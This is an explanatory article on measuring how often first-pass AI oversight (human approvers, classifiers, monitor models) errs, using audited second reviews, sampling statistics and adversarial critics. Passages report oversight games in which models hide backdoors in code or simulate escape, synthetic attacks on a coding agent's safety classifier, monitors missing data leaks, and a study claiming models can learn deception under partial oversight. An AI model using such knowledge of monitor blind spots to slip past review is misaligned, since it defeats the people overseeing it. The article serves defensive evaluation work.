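# Estimating the error rate of first-pass oversight from a later adversarial review

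## What first-pass oversight is and what its error rate means

First-pass oversight is the quick check that decides whether a piece of work from an AI system goes forward. The work might be a change to a program, an answer to a customer, or a command that an AI agent (a model that operates a computer on someone's behalf) is about to run. The first reviewer, which may be a hurried person, a small, cheap model or an automated test, approves or rejects the work. A second review later examines the same decision with more time, skill, tools or evidence. It is adversarial when someone is rewarded for finding what is wrong with the first decision. Patent offices, courts and health insurers have long let people contest a first decision before a second reviewer. Operators of AI systems can use the same method to estimate how often their first reviewers are wrong.

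### Cheap decisions without a failure rate

Most research on this subject is called scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Dario Amodei and colleagues had defined it in 2016 as the problem of making good use of scarce human oversight in training. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, regard this scarcity as the nearer danger, because the volume of AI output can overwhelm human reviewers long before any single output is too hard for an expert to follow.

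*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once a system is in use, the overseer is often just a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Software companies increasingly use another model as the overseer. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) described a code-review model that reads every change OpenAI's engineers propose to the company's internal repositories. She wrote that human attention does not keep pace with the exponential growth in the volume of code.

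The approval rate is the easiest number to collect about such a reviewer, but it reveals very little about how often the reviewer misses something dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people using the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. The rate could be that high because nearly all the commands are safe or because people click without reading. So Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each coding session, swapped one prompt for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers in a practice environment have less to lose than developers working on their own code, so developers may stop more than 13.6%.

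Other dangerous technologies have numerical safety standards. Engels, Baek and colleagues (*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, 2025) cite American limits of one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and one episode of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. They observe that guarantees for chains of AI overseers have mostly been qualitative.

They mistakenly call their aviation figure a requirement. The source they cite is a progress report on a goal set by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The agency's *Aviation Safety* page lists one such goal, fewer than 0.92 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in general aviation (roughly, private and other non-airline flying). That target applies to the whole sector's record, not to individual aircraft. The FAA does use probabilities in certifying large airplanes. Since 1982, according to the advisory circular *AC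 25.1309-1B*, it has attached numerical values to phrases such as "extremely improbable" to supplement engineering judgment, not replace it.

The contrast still holds after the correction. *General Aviation Fatal Accident Rate Drops So Far in 2026* (General Aviation News, August 2026) put the year's estimated fatal accident rate at 0.52, against a target of 0.91. Anyone can make that comparison because crashes are easy to notice and someone counts them.

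Engels and colleagues tried to supply a number for AI by means of games. A model they call the Houdini tries to get something past a usually weaker model, the Guard. In Backdoor Code, for instance, the Houdini hides a malicious behavior in a program and the Guard inspects the program. From the win rates they computed Elo ratings, the chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts the result. A Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

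1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

They then fitted how each rating changes with a model's general ability, and calculated the chance that oversight succeeds at every step of a chain in which each Guard oversees a somewhat stronger model that then becomes the next Guard. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first Guard and the last Houdini, the best chain succeeds 9.4% of the time in Wargames (a simulated escape attempt), 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 13.5% in Mafia (a party game of hidden identities). In Debate, where two models argue opposite sides before a judge, it succeeds 51.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected if the judge tossed a coin.

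These estimates come from simplified contests in which older models were instructed to cheat. The experimenters also knew the truth in every game because they had assigned the roles themselves, whereas someone running a real first reviewer doesn't have the correct answers to check it against.

### The same 60 mistakes, as 0.63% and as 30%

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are bad. The first reviewer catches 140 of those and lets the other 60 through. It also rejects 294 of the 9,800 good outputs.

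| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Good outputs | 9,506 | 294 | 9,800 |
| Total | 9,566 | 434 | 10,000 |

There are 60 false approvals (approvals that should have been rejections) and 294 false rejections (rejections that should have been approvals). The error rates calculated from these counts depend heavily on the choice of denominator.

The false-approval rate is the share of approvals that are wrong, here 60 of 9,566, or 0.63%. The miss rate is the share of bad outputs that the first reviewer approves, here 60 of 200, or 30%. Both rates describe the same 60 outputs. A company could truthfully advertise that more than 99% of the outputs its reviewer approves are sound, even though the reviewer misses almost a third of the bad ones. Similarly, the reviewer rejects only 3% of the good outputs, yet 68% of its rejections (294 of 434) are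 wrong, because good outputs outnumber bad ones by 49 to one.

An overall error rate is less informative than either. This reviewer gets 354 decisions wrong, or 3.5%. A reviewer that approved everything unread would catch nothing, yet it would get only 200 wrong, or 2%.

A short formula connects the rates. Let b be the share of outputs that are bad, m the miss rate, and f the share of good outputs that the reviewer rejects. Then

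false-approval rate = bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)).

With b = 0.02, m = 0.30 and f = 0.03, this comes to 0.006 / 0.9566, the 0.63% above. If the AI system gets worse and 1,000 of its 10,000 outputs are bad, an equally skilled reviewer approves 300 bad outputs among 9,030 approvals, and the false-approval rate rises to 3.3%. The false-approval rate can therefore rise without any change in the reviewer's skill. The miss rate stays at 30% in this case, which makes it the better measure of skill, but the false-approval rate is what matters to whoever receives the approved work.

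Published figures often give m and f but not b. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version of the same classifier, reports that the full system missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. The two rates trade off: a fast first stage alone missed only 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. The share of approved actions that were dangerous also depends on b. With these figures, that share is about 0.017% if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and about ten times that if one in 100 is. The 52 dangerous actions also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they include only those that somebody noticed.

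### Why nobody sees the 60

The table can list the 60 bad approvals only because the example stipulates them. A real operator has only the bottom row, which shows 9,566 approvals and 434 rejections. One in 159 approvals is bad, but it has the same label as the sound ones. The first reviewer can't identify the bad approvals, having just judged those outputs acceptable. A rejection may draw a complaint from whoever wanted the output, but a bad approval may do no visible harm for months, or do harm that nobody traces back to it.

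One way around this is to plant bad outputs and count how many are caught, as Anthropic did with its testers, which gives a miss rate for planted items. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tried synthetic attacks on the classifier. After repairs, the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were deliberately harder to catch and more malicious than what the agent does unprompted.

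The other way is to review real decisions again and look for disagreement. Suppose a second reviewer who never errs checks 1,000 of the 9,566 approvals, chosen at random. On average, the reviewer will find about six bad approvals, which implies about 60 in total. Most of the 60 remain unidentified, but the review gives a rough estimate of how many there are. In practice, second reviewers also make mistakes, and the decisions that people contest are seldom a random sample.

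Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that AI companies keep records of this kind for AI-written code and analyses. For each defect, the company would record whether it was found during review, after review but before release, or after release. They add that later checks may not catch all types of error equally well, and might be better at finding human mistakes than AI mistakes.

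Reviewers can change their verdict after spending more time on a case, even with no new evidence. Trębacz recalls several times when she dismissed a comment from the review model on her code, then examined it for an hour and found that the model had been right.

A larger case is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, used the automated grader of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems, as the first reviewer. Four maintainers of the projects concerned then reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. About half of the patches that passed the automated tests would not have been merged. METR had already adjusted this figure for inconsistency among the maintainers, who accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had merged years earlier.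 The AI agents date from 2024 and 2025, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

### Wrong in fact, or wrong on the evidence

The tests may not have erred on all those patches, because some of the maintainers' objections concerned code quality, which the tests could not check. Whether a decision was wrong in fact is a separate question from whether it was wrong given what the first reviewer could see.

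Medicine has dealt with the distinction for two decades. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes competing definitions of a diagnostic error. One judges a diagnosis against more definitive information that arrives later. Another counts only missed opportunities to reach the right diagnosis from the evidence available at the time.

Anthropic's classifier can err because it lacks evidence or because it misjudges the evidence it has. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the results of those commands, which keeps hostile text in the results from reaching it. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Approving an invented name would be an error, but a defensible one given what the classifier could see. In most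 of the misses Anthropic examined, however, the classifier had the evidence it needed. It identified the danger correctly but mistook something the user said for consent.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, puts a number on each part. The setting is a service that many customers share, where a monitor must decide from a single response whether it leaked another customer's data. Xu scores monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad cases blocked and the share of good cases approved. (The reviewer in the example above would score 83.5%, the average of 70% and 97%.) No monitor that reads one response can exceed

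1/2 + TV/2,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the clean and leaking responses differ as groups. It is 0 when they look exactly alike and 1 when they never overlap. Whatever lies above that ceiling is out of reach for any reviewer with this input. Whatever lies between the ceiling and the monitor's actual score is evidence it had and did not use.

When TV was 0, the leaks were invisible and no reviewer could beat chance. The nine language models tested, none newer than Claude Sonnet 4, scored at chance. When TV was 1, the leaks were as crude as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of them, but the models averaged 60.9%. In a follow-up test, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. On the invisible leaks, models stayed at chance when they only imagined rerunning the request with other customers' data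 changed, but reached 90.0% when given a real second run and a rule for comparing the two. A second review without new evidence will therefore keep missing what the first reviewer could not have seen.

The distinction changes what an operator should do about the 60 bad outputs that were approved. Suppose that 20 of the 200 bad outputs have a flaw that nothing in the first reviewer's view could reveal, and that all 20 were approved. The miss rate is still 30% if "bad" means bad in fact, but it is 40 of 180, or 22%, if "bad" means bad on the evidence available to the reviewer. A better reviewer with the same view could catch at most those 40, and only a wider view would help with the other 20. The 10,000-output example counts outputs that are bad in fact, because flaws affect the people who use the approved outputs whether or not the reviewer could have seen them. There is some reason to expect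 the share of bad outputs with invisible flaws to grow, because *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) argues that a model can learn to deceive when it trains on feedback from people who observe only part of what it does.

Second reviewers can easily confuse the two meanings of the error rate. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* describes how people who review medical cases overestimate how probable the correct diagnosis was at the time once they know the outcome. Someone judging the first reviewer's skill should therefore start with the material the first reviewer had and learn the outcome afterwards, but someone estimating how many bad outputs got through should use all the available evidence.

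## Choosing which decisions to review again

Few operators can review all 10,000 decisions a second time, so they review a sample. How they choose the sample matters as much as its size. Suppose a second reviewer checks 1,000 of the 9,566 approvals and finds 17 bad ones. If someone picked those 1,000 by hand, the other 8,566 could all be sound or all be bad. The total number of bad approvals could then be anything from 17 to 8,583, and the labels alone can't narrow that range. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds of this kind for partly audited sets of answers. Operators can make a better estimate only if they drew the sample at random, with known probabilities.

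### A simple random audit

In the simplest random audit, the operator lists every approval and picks some at random for the second reviewer, with each approval equally likely to be chosen. We assume for now that the second reviewer never errs. A sample of 500 will then contain about three of the 60 bad approvals on average. An operator who finds exactly three would estimate a false-approval rate of 0.6%, close to the true 0.63%. But the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time) runs from about 0.12% to 1.7%, or from 12 to 167 bad approvals.

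About one such audit in 25 finds no errors at all. The estimate is then 0%, which nobody should believe, but the operator can still calculate an upper bound. If the true rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen approvals are all sound is about (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 500 clean reviews, the bound is 0.6%. The true rate in the example is slightly higher, so an operator who drew a clean sample would state a bound that is too low. A 95% bound can fail this way up to one time in 20.

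Drug-safety staff use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also applies to subgroups, where the bound is much weaker. If only 50 of the 500 audited approvals involved deleting files, and all 50 were sound, the upper bound on the error rate for deletions is 6%.

Finding zero errors also means little unless we know how hard anyone looked, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out about drug trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a published 0% with no denominator or rounding rule does not show that the count was zero. For example, four errors in 1,000 round to 0% at the nearest whole percent.

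### How many reviews are enough

The same equation gives the sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to tests in which people try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. If the true rate of harmful outputs is 1%, it takes 299 trials to bring the chance of seeing none below 5%. At 0.1% it takes 2,995 trials, and at 0.01% it takes 29,956. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items. A widely used one has 520, and at a true rate of 0.1% it would miss the problem entirely 59% of the time.

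Estimating a rate takes more reviews than bounding it. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many errors the reviews find. With k errors, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is roughly 1/√k of the rate itself. To estimate a rate near 0.63% to within half its value, with 95% confidence, an operator needs enough reviews to find about 15 errors on average. In a large stream of approvals, that takes about 2,400 reviews. Getting within a tenth of the value takes about 61,000.

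These figures assume independent draws. An AI agent may repeat the same mistake many times in one session, so ten approvals from one session reveal less than ten approvals from ten sessions. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. Suppose an operator draws 50 sessions and reviews ten approvals from each. With ρ = 0.1 the divisor is 1.9, so the 500 reviews are worth about 263 independent ones. If all 500 are clean, the upper bound is roughly 1.1%, not 0.6%. (Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends a model of the dependence where it is strong.) Drawing individual approvals from the whole list avoids the problem, though the second reviewer then has to learn the background of far more sessions.

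### Sampling the risky approvals more heavily

In a simple random audit, nearly all the outputs reviewed are sound. Most operators have some idea of where the errors are, for example from the first reviewer's confidence or the type of command. In stratified sampling, the operator uses a risk score based on such signals to sort the decisions into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each.

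Suppose the riskiest 957 approvals include 36 of the 60 errors, and the other 8,609 include 24. The operator reviews 400 of the risky approvals and finds 15 errors, then reviews 600 of the others and finds 2. Pooling the results gives 17 errors in 1,000 reviews, or 1.7%. This is nearly three times the true rate because risky approvals make up 40% of the sample but only 10% of all approvals.

To correct this, the operator weights each reviewed approval by one over its chance of selection. A risky approval had a chance of 400/957, so it stands for 957/400 = 2.39 approvals. One of the others had a chance of 600/8,609 and stands for 14.35. The estimated number of bad approvals is

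15 × 2.39 + 2 × 14.35 = 64.6,

and 64.6 of 9,566 is 0.68%.

The table shows what happens when the operator divides the 1,000 reviews differently. The approvals and their errors are the same in every row.

| Reviews (risky / other) | Errors found, on average | Pooled rate | Standard error of the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 6.3 | 0.6% | 0.24 points |
| 100 / 900 | 6.3 | 0.6% | 0.23 points |
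| 286 / 714 | 12.7 | 1.3% | 0.19 points |
| 400 / 600 | 16.7 | 1.7% | 0.20 points |
| 800 / 200 | 30.7 | 3.1% | 0.33 points |

The pooled rate climbs from 0.6% to 3.1% only because the operator reviews more of the risky approvals. The weighted estimate averages 0.63% in every row, and only its precision changes. A simple random audit would need about 1,330 reviews to match the precision of the 400/600 split. The 800/200 split finds the most errors but gives the least precise estimate, because each of the 200 lower-risk reviews represents 43 approvals. One more or one fewer error among those reviews changes the estimate by 0.45 percentage points.

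The 286/714 split gives the most precise estimate. It follows Neyman allocation, which assigns reviews to each stratum in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the outcome within that stratum. For an error rate p, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The risky approvals are wrong 13.5 times as often as the others, but their standard deviation is only 3.6 times as large, so this split reviews them at 3.6 times the rate.

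But the operator needs to know the error rates to work this out. For this reason, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring a deployed model. Instead, they give each stratum reviews in proportion to its size, then favor items with higher risk scores within each stratum. On a classifier of handwritten digits with a 0.99% error rate, their estimate from 100 labels had about one ninth the mean squared error of random sampling. The results varied a lot between datasets, however. On one set of breast-cancer data, sampling by risk score without strata did slightly worse than random sampling.

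Choi and colleagues found that simple proportional allocation was good enough in their setting. They sorted 8,000 GPT-5.5 answers to multiple-choice questions into strata by the model's stated confidence; 80.5% of the answers were right. With 200 labels, the estimate's typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every stratum got the same number of reviews, 2.46 with proportional allocation, and 2.41 with the ideal Neyman split. Wrong answers were common in that setting, but in the running example errors are rare and concentrated, and proportional allocation (the 100/900 row) barely improves on a simple random sample.

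A bad risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided the weights are right. Choi and colleagues used GPT-5.5's confidence only for sorting, so it did not have to be accurate for their method to work.

The social network Pinterest has relied on the same property for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's daily audit of what users see. The audit is more likely to select posts that have more views and higher risk scores from a model, and it weights each selected post by one over its chance of selection. The sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as one selected by views alone. In a simulation, making the risk score much worse widened the confidence interval by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value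 on average. Favoring risky posts too strongly can also make the estimate less precise. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

An operator whose aim is to fix errors has a different problem and may do well to review only the riskiest items. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give the error rate that remains among unreviewed answers as

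(overall error rate) × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share of answers reviewed).

Reviewing all 957 risky approvals would catch 60% of the errors and leave a rate of 0.63% × 0.4 / 0.9, or 0.28%, among the rest. But an operator who never sampled the rest could not know that 24 errors remained. The ranking may also become less accurate. Gulati and Wunder trained risk scores on one set of mathematics problems, and the scores were worse at ranking errors on another set for all three models they tested.

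### Rejections, and decisions missing from the list

Auditing only approvals gives the false-approval rate but not the miss rate, which also depends on the 140 bad outputs among the rejections. The audit would give the same result if the first reviewer had received none of those 140 and so had caught no bad outputs.

So the first reviewer's verdict should be a stratum too. Suppose the operator also reviews 100 of the 434 rejections, chosen at random, and agrees with 32 of them. Each reviewed rejection represents 4.34 rejections, so the first reviewer correctly rejected about 139 bad outputs. With the estimated 64.6 bad approvals, the miss rate is 64.6 / (64.6 + 138.9), or 32% (the true rate is 30%). The other 68 reviewed rejections were mistakes, which implies about 295 false rejections (the true number is 294). These estimates needed only 100 extra reviews because errors among rejections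 are common.

Every decision must have a nonzero chance of selection. Suppose 500 approvals came from sessions that crashed before the log was saved, and these contain 30 of the 60 errors. The operator draws the sample from the log, which lists the other 9,066 approvals. Even if the second reviewer checks all of them, the result is 30 errors in 9,066, or 0.33%, about half the true rate. Reviewing more decisions from the log would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Weighting each decision by one over its chance of selection can't help either, because that weight is undefined when the chance is zero.

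Kaur makes the general point that finding no errors in one set of items places no upper limit on the error rate in other items, unless something links the two. In Kaur's comparison, the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled real users' questions.

When Pinterest's models have not yet scored a new post, Pinterest gives it a stand-in score, such as the day's median. It also adds a small constant to every score so that every listed post has some chance of selection. A post missing from the list still cannot be selected. An operator overseeing an agent can look for similar gaps by comparing the length of its own list with an independent count, such as the number of commands the agent ran.

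### Checking the results before the audit is finished

Operators will want to look at the results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear, but doing so breaks the guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval. Suppose the true error rate is 1% and the operator wants to show that it is lower. A planned audit of 299 decisions has a 5% chance of finding no errors and wrongly supporting that claim. Now suppose the operator continues after finding an error in the first 299, and accepts one error in 473 reviews or, failing that, two in 628. Each of those results, taken alone, also has a 95% upper bound just below 1%. But the operator now has three chances to be wrong, so the total probability of a false claim is about 9%, and it rises with every further look.

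The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them, from the first review to the last, contain the true value. *RiLACS* (2021) applies this method to election audits. Auditors draw ballots at random and certify the reported outcome as soon as the whole interval supports it. They can keep sampling for extra assurance without raising the risk of error. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) extends the method to transactions weighted by their value and to any sampling scheme, so it also suits an audit that samples risky decisions more often.

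One way to build such a sequence uses imaginary bets. Each possible error rate has a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against that rate, at odds that would be fair if the rate were the true one. If it is the true one, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. At any moment, the interval consists of the rates whose gamblers have not yet reached $20.

A gambler betting against an error rate of 1% could stake everything on each review being clean. After 299 clean reviews, $1 would have grown to $20, which agrees with the rule of three, but a single error would have lost it all. A gambler who stakes only half each time needs 595 clean reviews to reach $20, but an error only halves the money. This is why intervals that stay valid at every look are wider than ordinary ones.

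*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates a related bound, an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a type of failure not yet seen. The limit stays valid throughout testing. The experiment drew from 4,961 recorded coding sessions already sorted by failure type, so that the limit could be compared with the true value after each draw.

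### Adaptive audits of LLM judges

As results arrive, auditors can also change each item's chance of selection. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a confidence sequence in a method called AAELI. Language models judge every item cheaply, and people label only some of them. The method estimates the average human label, which could be the share of items on which a person disagrees with the first reviewer.

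AAELI begins by auditing at a constant rate until it has at least 30 human labels. From then on, it uses the labels collected so far to predict two things about each new item: the human label, and how uncertain that label is. It sets the chance of an audit in proportion to the predicted standard deviation, which is Neyman allocation applied item by item. A minimum chance keeps every item eligible. In its standard form, the calculation then gives each item the value

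f + (R/π)(Y − f),

where f is the predicted label, Y is the human label, π is the chance of an audit, and R is 1 if the audit takes place and 0 if not. Averaged over the random choice, this equals Y even when the prediction is poor. For example, take an approval with a predicted error chance of 0.01 and an audit chance of 0.1. It counts as 0.01 if nobody audits it, as −0.09 if a person finds it sound and as 9.91 if a person finds it bad. AAELI also adjusts the predictions for bias as it goes.

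Gao and colleagues compared it with several existing methods on three real datasets, measuring how many human labels each method needed to produce an interval 0.10 wide.

| Dataset | What the audit estimated | AAELI | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | How often an AI judge agrees with people about which of two answers is better | about 870 | about 1,100 |
| AllSides | Average political leaning of news articles | 483 | 566 |
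| Misinfo | Share of headlines containing misinformation | 616 | 742 |

The savings range from 15% to 21%. In simulations, the sequence kept its stated coverage even when every AI judge had the same bias or their errors were highly correlated. The human audits guarantee the coverage, so weak judges only widen the interval.

Auditing the items on which the AI judges disagreed did markedly worse than auditing at a constant rate, and auditing those on which they were undecided did no better. An audit helps most where the human label is hard to predict, and several models can agree on an answer that people dispute. AAELI's own selection rule needed only about 10% fewer labels than a constant rate. Much of AAELI's advantage over older methods came from how it combined the labels with the predictions.

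The continuously valid interval, which lets the operator stop at any time, was 0.054 wide after 10,000 simulated items and about 2,000 human labels, compared with 0.034 for an interval calculated once at the end. An operator who has a fixed budget and doesn't plan to stop early should calculate the interval once at the end. AAELI assumes that human labels contain no mistakes and that the population stays the same, so an operator who updates the AI system partway through an audit should start a new one.

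The true averages in these tests lay between 0.5 and 0.62, so they provide little evidence about an error rate of 0.6%. In the running example, the ideal split of 1,000 reviews gives an estimate with about 31% less variance than the proportional split does, which suggests that adaptive selection could save more when errors are rare and concentrated. But the software would have to estimate where errors are concentrated from the dozen or so found in 1,000 reviews.

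## Running the adversarial review and deciding what counts as a reversal

So far we have assumed that the second reviewer never errs. Real reviewers miss flaws and object to sound work, and how often depends partly on how the operator sets up the review. The operator can correct the final rate for false reversals, but the estimate depends less on this correction when there are fewer false reversals.

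### Hiding the first verdict

Second reviewers who know the first verdict tend to repeat it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 222 items that a small model had misclassified while checking messaging campaigns for prohibited content. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when the prompt left out the small model's label, but only 11.3% when it was included. The team also gave GPT-4.1 false labels for items that the small model had classified correctly. Of the 167 such items that GPT-4.1 got right without a label, it switched to the false label on 17 (10%).

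Leaving out earlier verdicts is more reliable than warning the reviewer to disregard them. The warning cut the switches to 7 of 163 in this task, but it did not reduce the effect of a low earlier score when GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5. The effect of earlier scores also varies by task. Across eight models, a failing earlier score lowered new scores by an average of 0.34 points for factual answers and 0.05 for code reviews.

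People defer as well. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four difficult two-option questions each and let them question a language model before giving a final answer. The participants knew that the model was usually right. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% before the conversation to 81% after it. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model.

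Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second does not make the two independent. Even without the label, GPT-4.1 repeated the small model's exact mistake on 65.8% of the 222 items. A second reviewer with different training, tools or evidence is less likely to make the same mistakes as the first.

Blinding also requires the operator to mix rejections into the review queue, because if it contains only approvals, everyone knows the first verdict. The operator needs some rejections anyway to estimate the miss rate. A critic whose job is to attack approvals can't be blind to the first verdict, but the person who settles the dispute can be, as long as critics examine rejected outputs too.

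### More time, tools and records

Extra resources help most when they let the reviewer check something. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 reviewer that had access to the whole code repository and could run programs caught more critical issues, and raised fewer false alarms, than one that saw only the proposed change. Trębacz also reports that when her team varied the reviewer's compute, a small fraction of the amount used to write the code was enough to find a large share of the known serious bugs, and most of the extra compute went into reducing false alarms. As compute shrank, performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test covered only bugs that people had already found, so it could not show whether more compute would uncover new ones.

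More research can also strengthen a mistaken belief. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants looked up a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

A long record of the AI system's own work has both benefits and drawbacks for a different reason. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five language models restaurant recommendations to audit. Each recommendation had to meet several criteria, and half of them violated exactly one. Customer reviews on the screen always revealed the violation. The experimenters varied only the account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation, from no account to a detailed one that described a check of every criterion.

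One might expect a thorough-looking account to lull the overseers, but they caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, whatever the account. Instead, they rejected more of the good ones. False alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. Two measures from signal detection theory separate a reviewer's skill from its readiness to reject. If H is the share of bad items rejected, F is the share of good items rejected, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

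d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The skill measure, d′, stayed about the same (2.42 without the account and 2.66 with it). The threshold, c, fell from −0.94 to −1.59, so the overseers needed less reason to reject. Most of the change came from three open-weight models. One of them, Qwen3-Next-80B, went from rejecting 58% of good recommendations to 96% under the most elaborate account. Two Claude Opus models changed much less.

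About 60% of the stated reasons for false alarms were that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labeling each review with its restaurant eliminated that complaint and reduced false alarms in every model, but the three susceptible models still rejected more good work as the account grew longer. An operator can therefore improve an oversight review by linking each piece of evidence to what it concerns and by withholding the AI system's claims to have checked its own work.

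False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Chen and colleagues calculate that, when half the items are flawed, the detailed account is worth including only if a missed error is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. In the running example, where 0.63% of approvals are wrong, the same rates of missed errors and false alarms would raise that threshold to about 2,400 times.

### A critic with a reason to find flaws

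An ordinary second reviewer can glance at an output, find nothing obviously wrong and agree with the first reviewer. An adversary gets no credit for agreeing, so they look for a specific flaw, such as an input that crashes the program or a command that nobody authorized. But an adversary who finds no serious flaw has a reason to report a trivial or imaginary one.

OpenAI saw both effects with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of ChatGPT's answers. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just discovered it. They then compared several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. OpenAI used these comparisons to reward the model (*Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4*, 2024).

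On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also caught more inserted bugs than contractors did, but it invented more problems. To adjust this balance, the researchers had CriticGPT write many candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest score, which included a bonus for each problem raised. A larger bonus produced critiques that caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer problems.

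The experiment closest to an audit of a first reviewer used ChatGPT training data. The researchers had CriticGPT write one critique of each answer in a large set that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of them not code. Where the critique claimed a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

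The 24% is a share of only the "flawless" answers in which CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, not of all "flawless" answers. If it had claimed a problem in half of them, the confirmed problems would amount to 12% of all "flawless" answers, plus whatever the critic missed. The gap between 24% and 6% also partly reflects the critic's selection of suspicious answers, so it doesn't measure only how much better the contractors got at spotting problems. The contractors who confirmed the problems had also read CriticGPT's claims first, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing invented problems.

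In another test, critiques gave contractors no significant help on hard problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a programming-competition problem, without running the code.

Later reviewers have become more selective. Trębacz considers CriticGPT unsuitable for practical deployment and describes a successor that OpenAI trained to keep false alarms low, at some cost in bugs caught. A comment is worth making if

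P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm)

is positive. Suppose a comment takes half an hour to check and a false alarm wastes another half hour. If a real bug would cost ten hours later, the comment is worth making whenever it has at least a 10% chance of being right. If the flaw would cost only 45 minutes, the comment needs an 80% chance.

This rule suits a tool that interrupts programmers, but an auditor who wants to count errors should accept more false alarms, because someone else will check each objection before it counts. A critic that reports only near-certain bugs will make the first reviewer look better than it is. Prompting can also help. For AI reviewers of scientific manuscripts, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) recommends telling the model to verify what it reads, as a low-effort default but not a complete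 solution.

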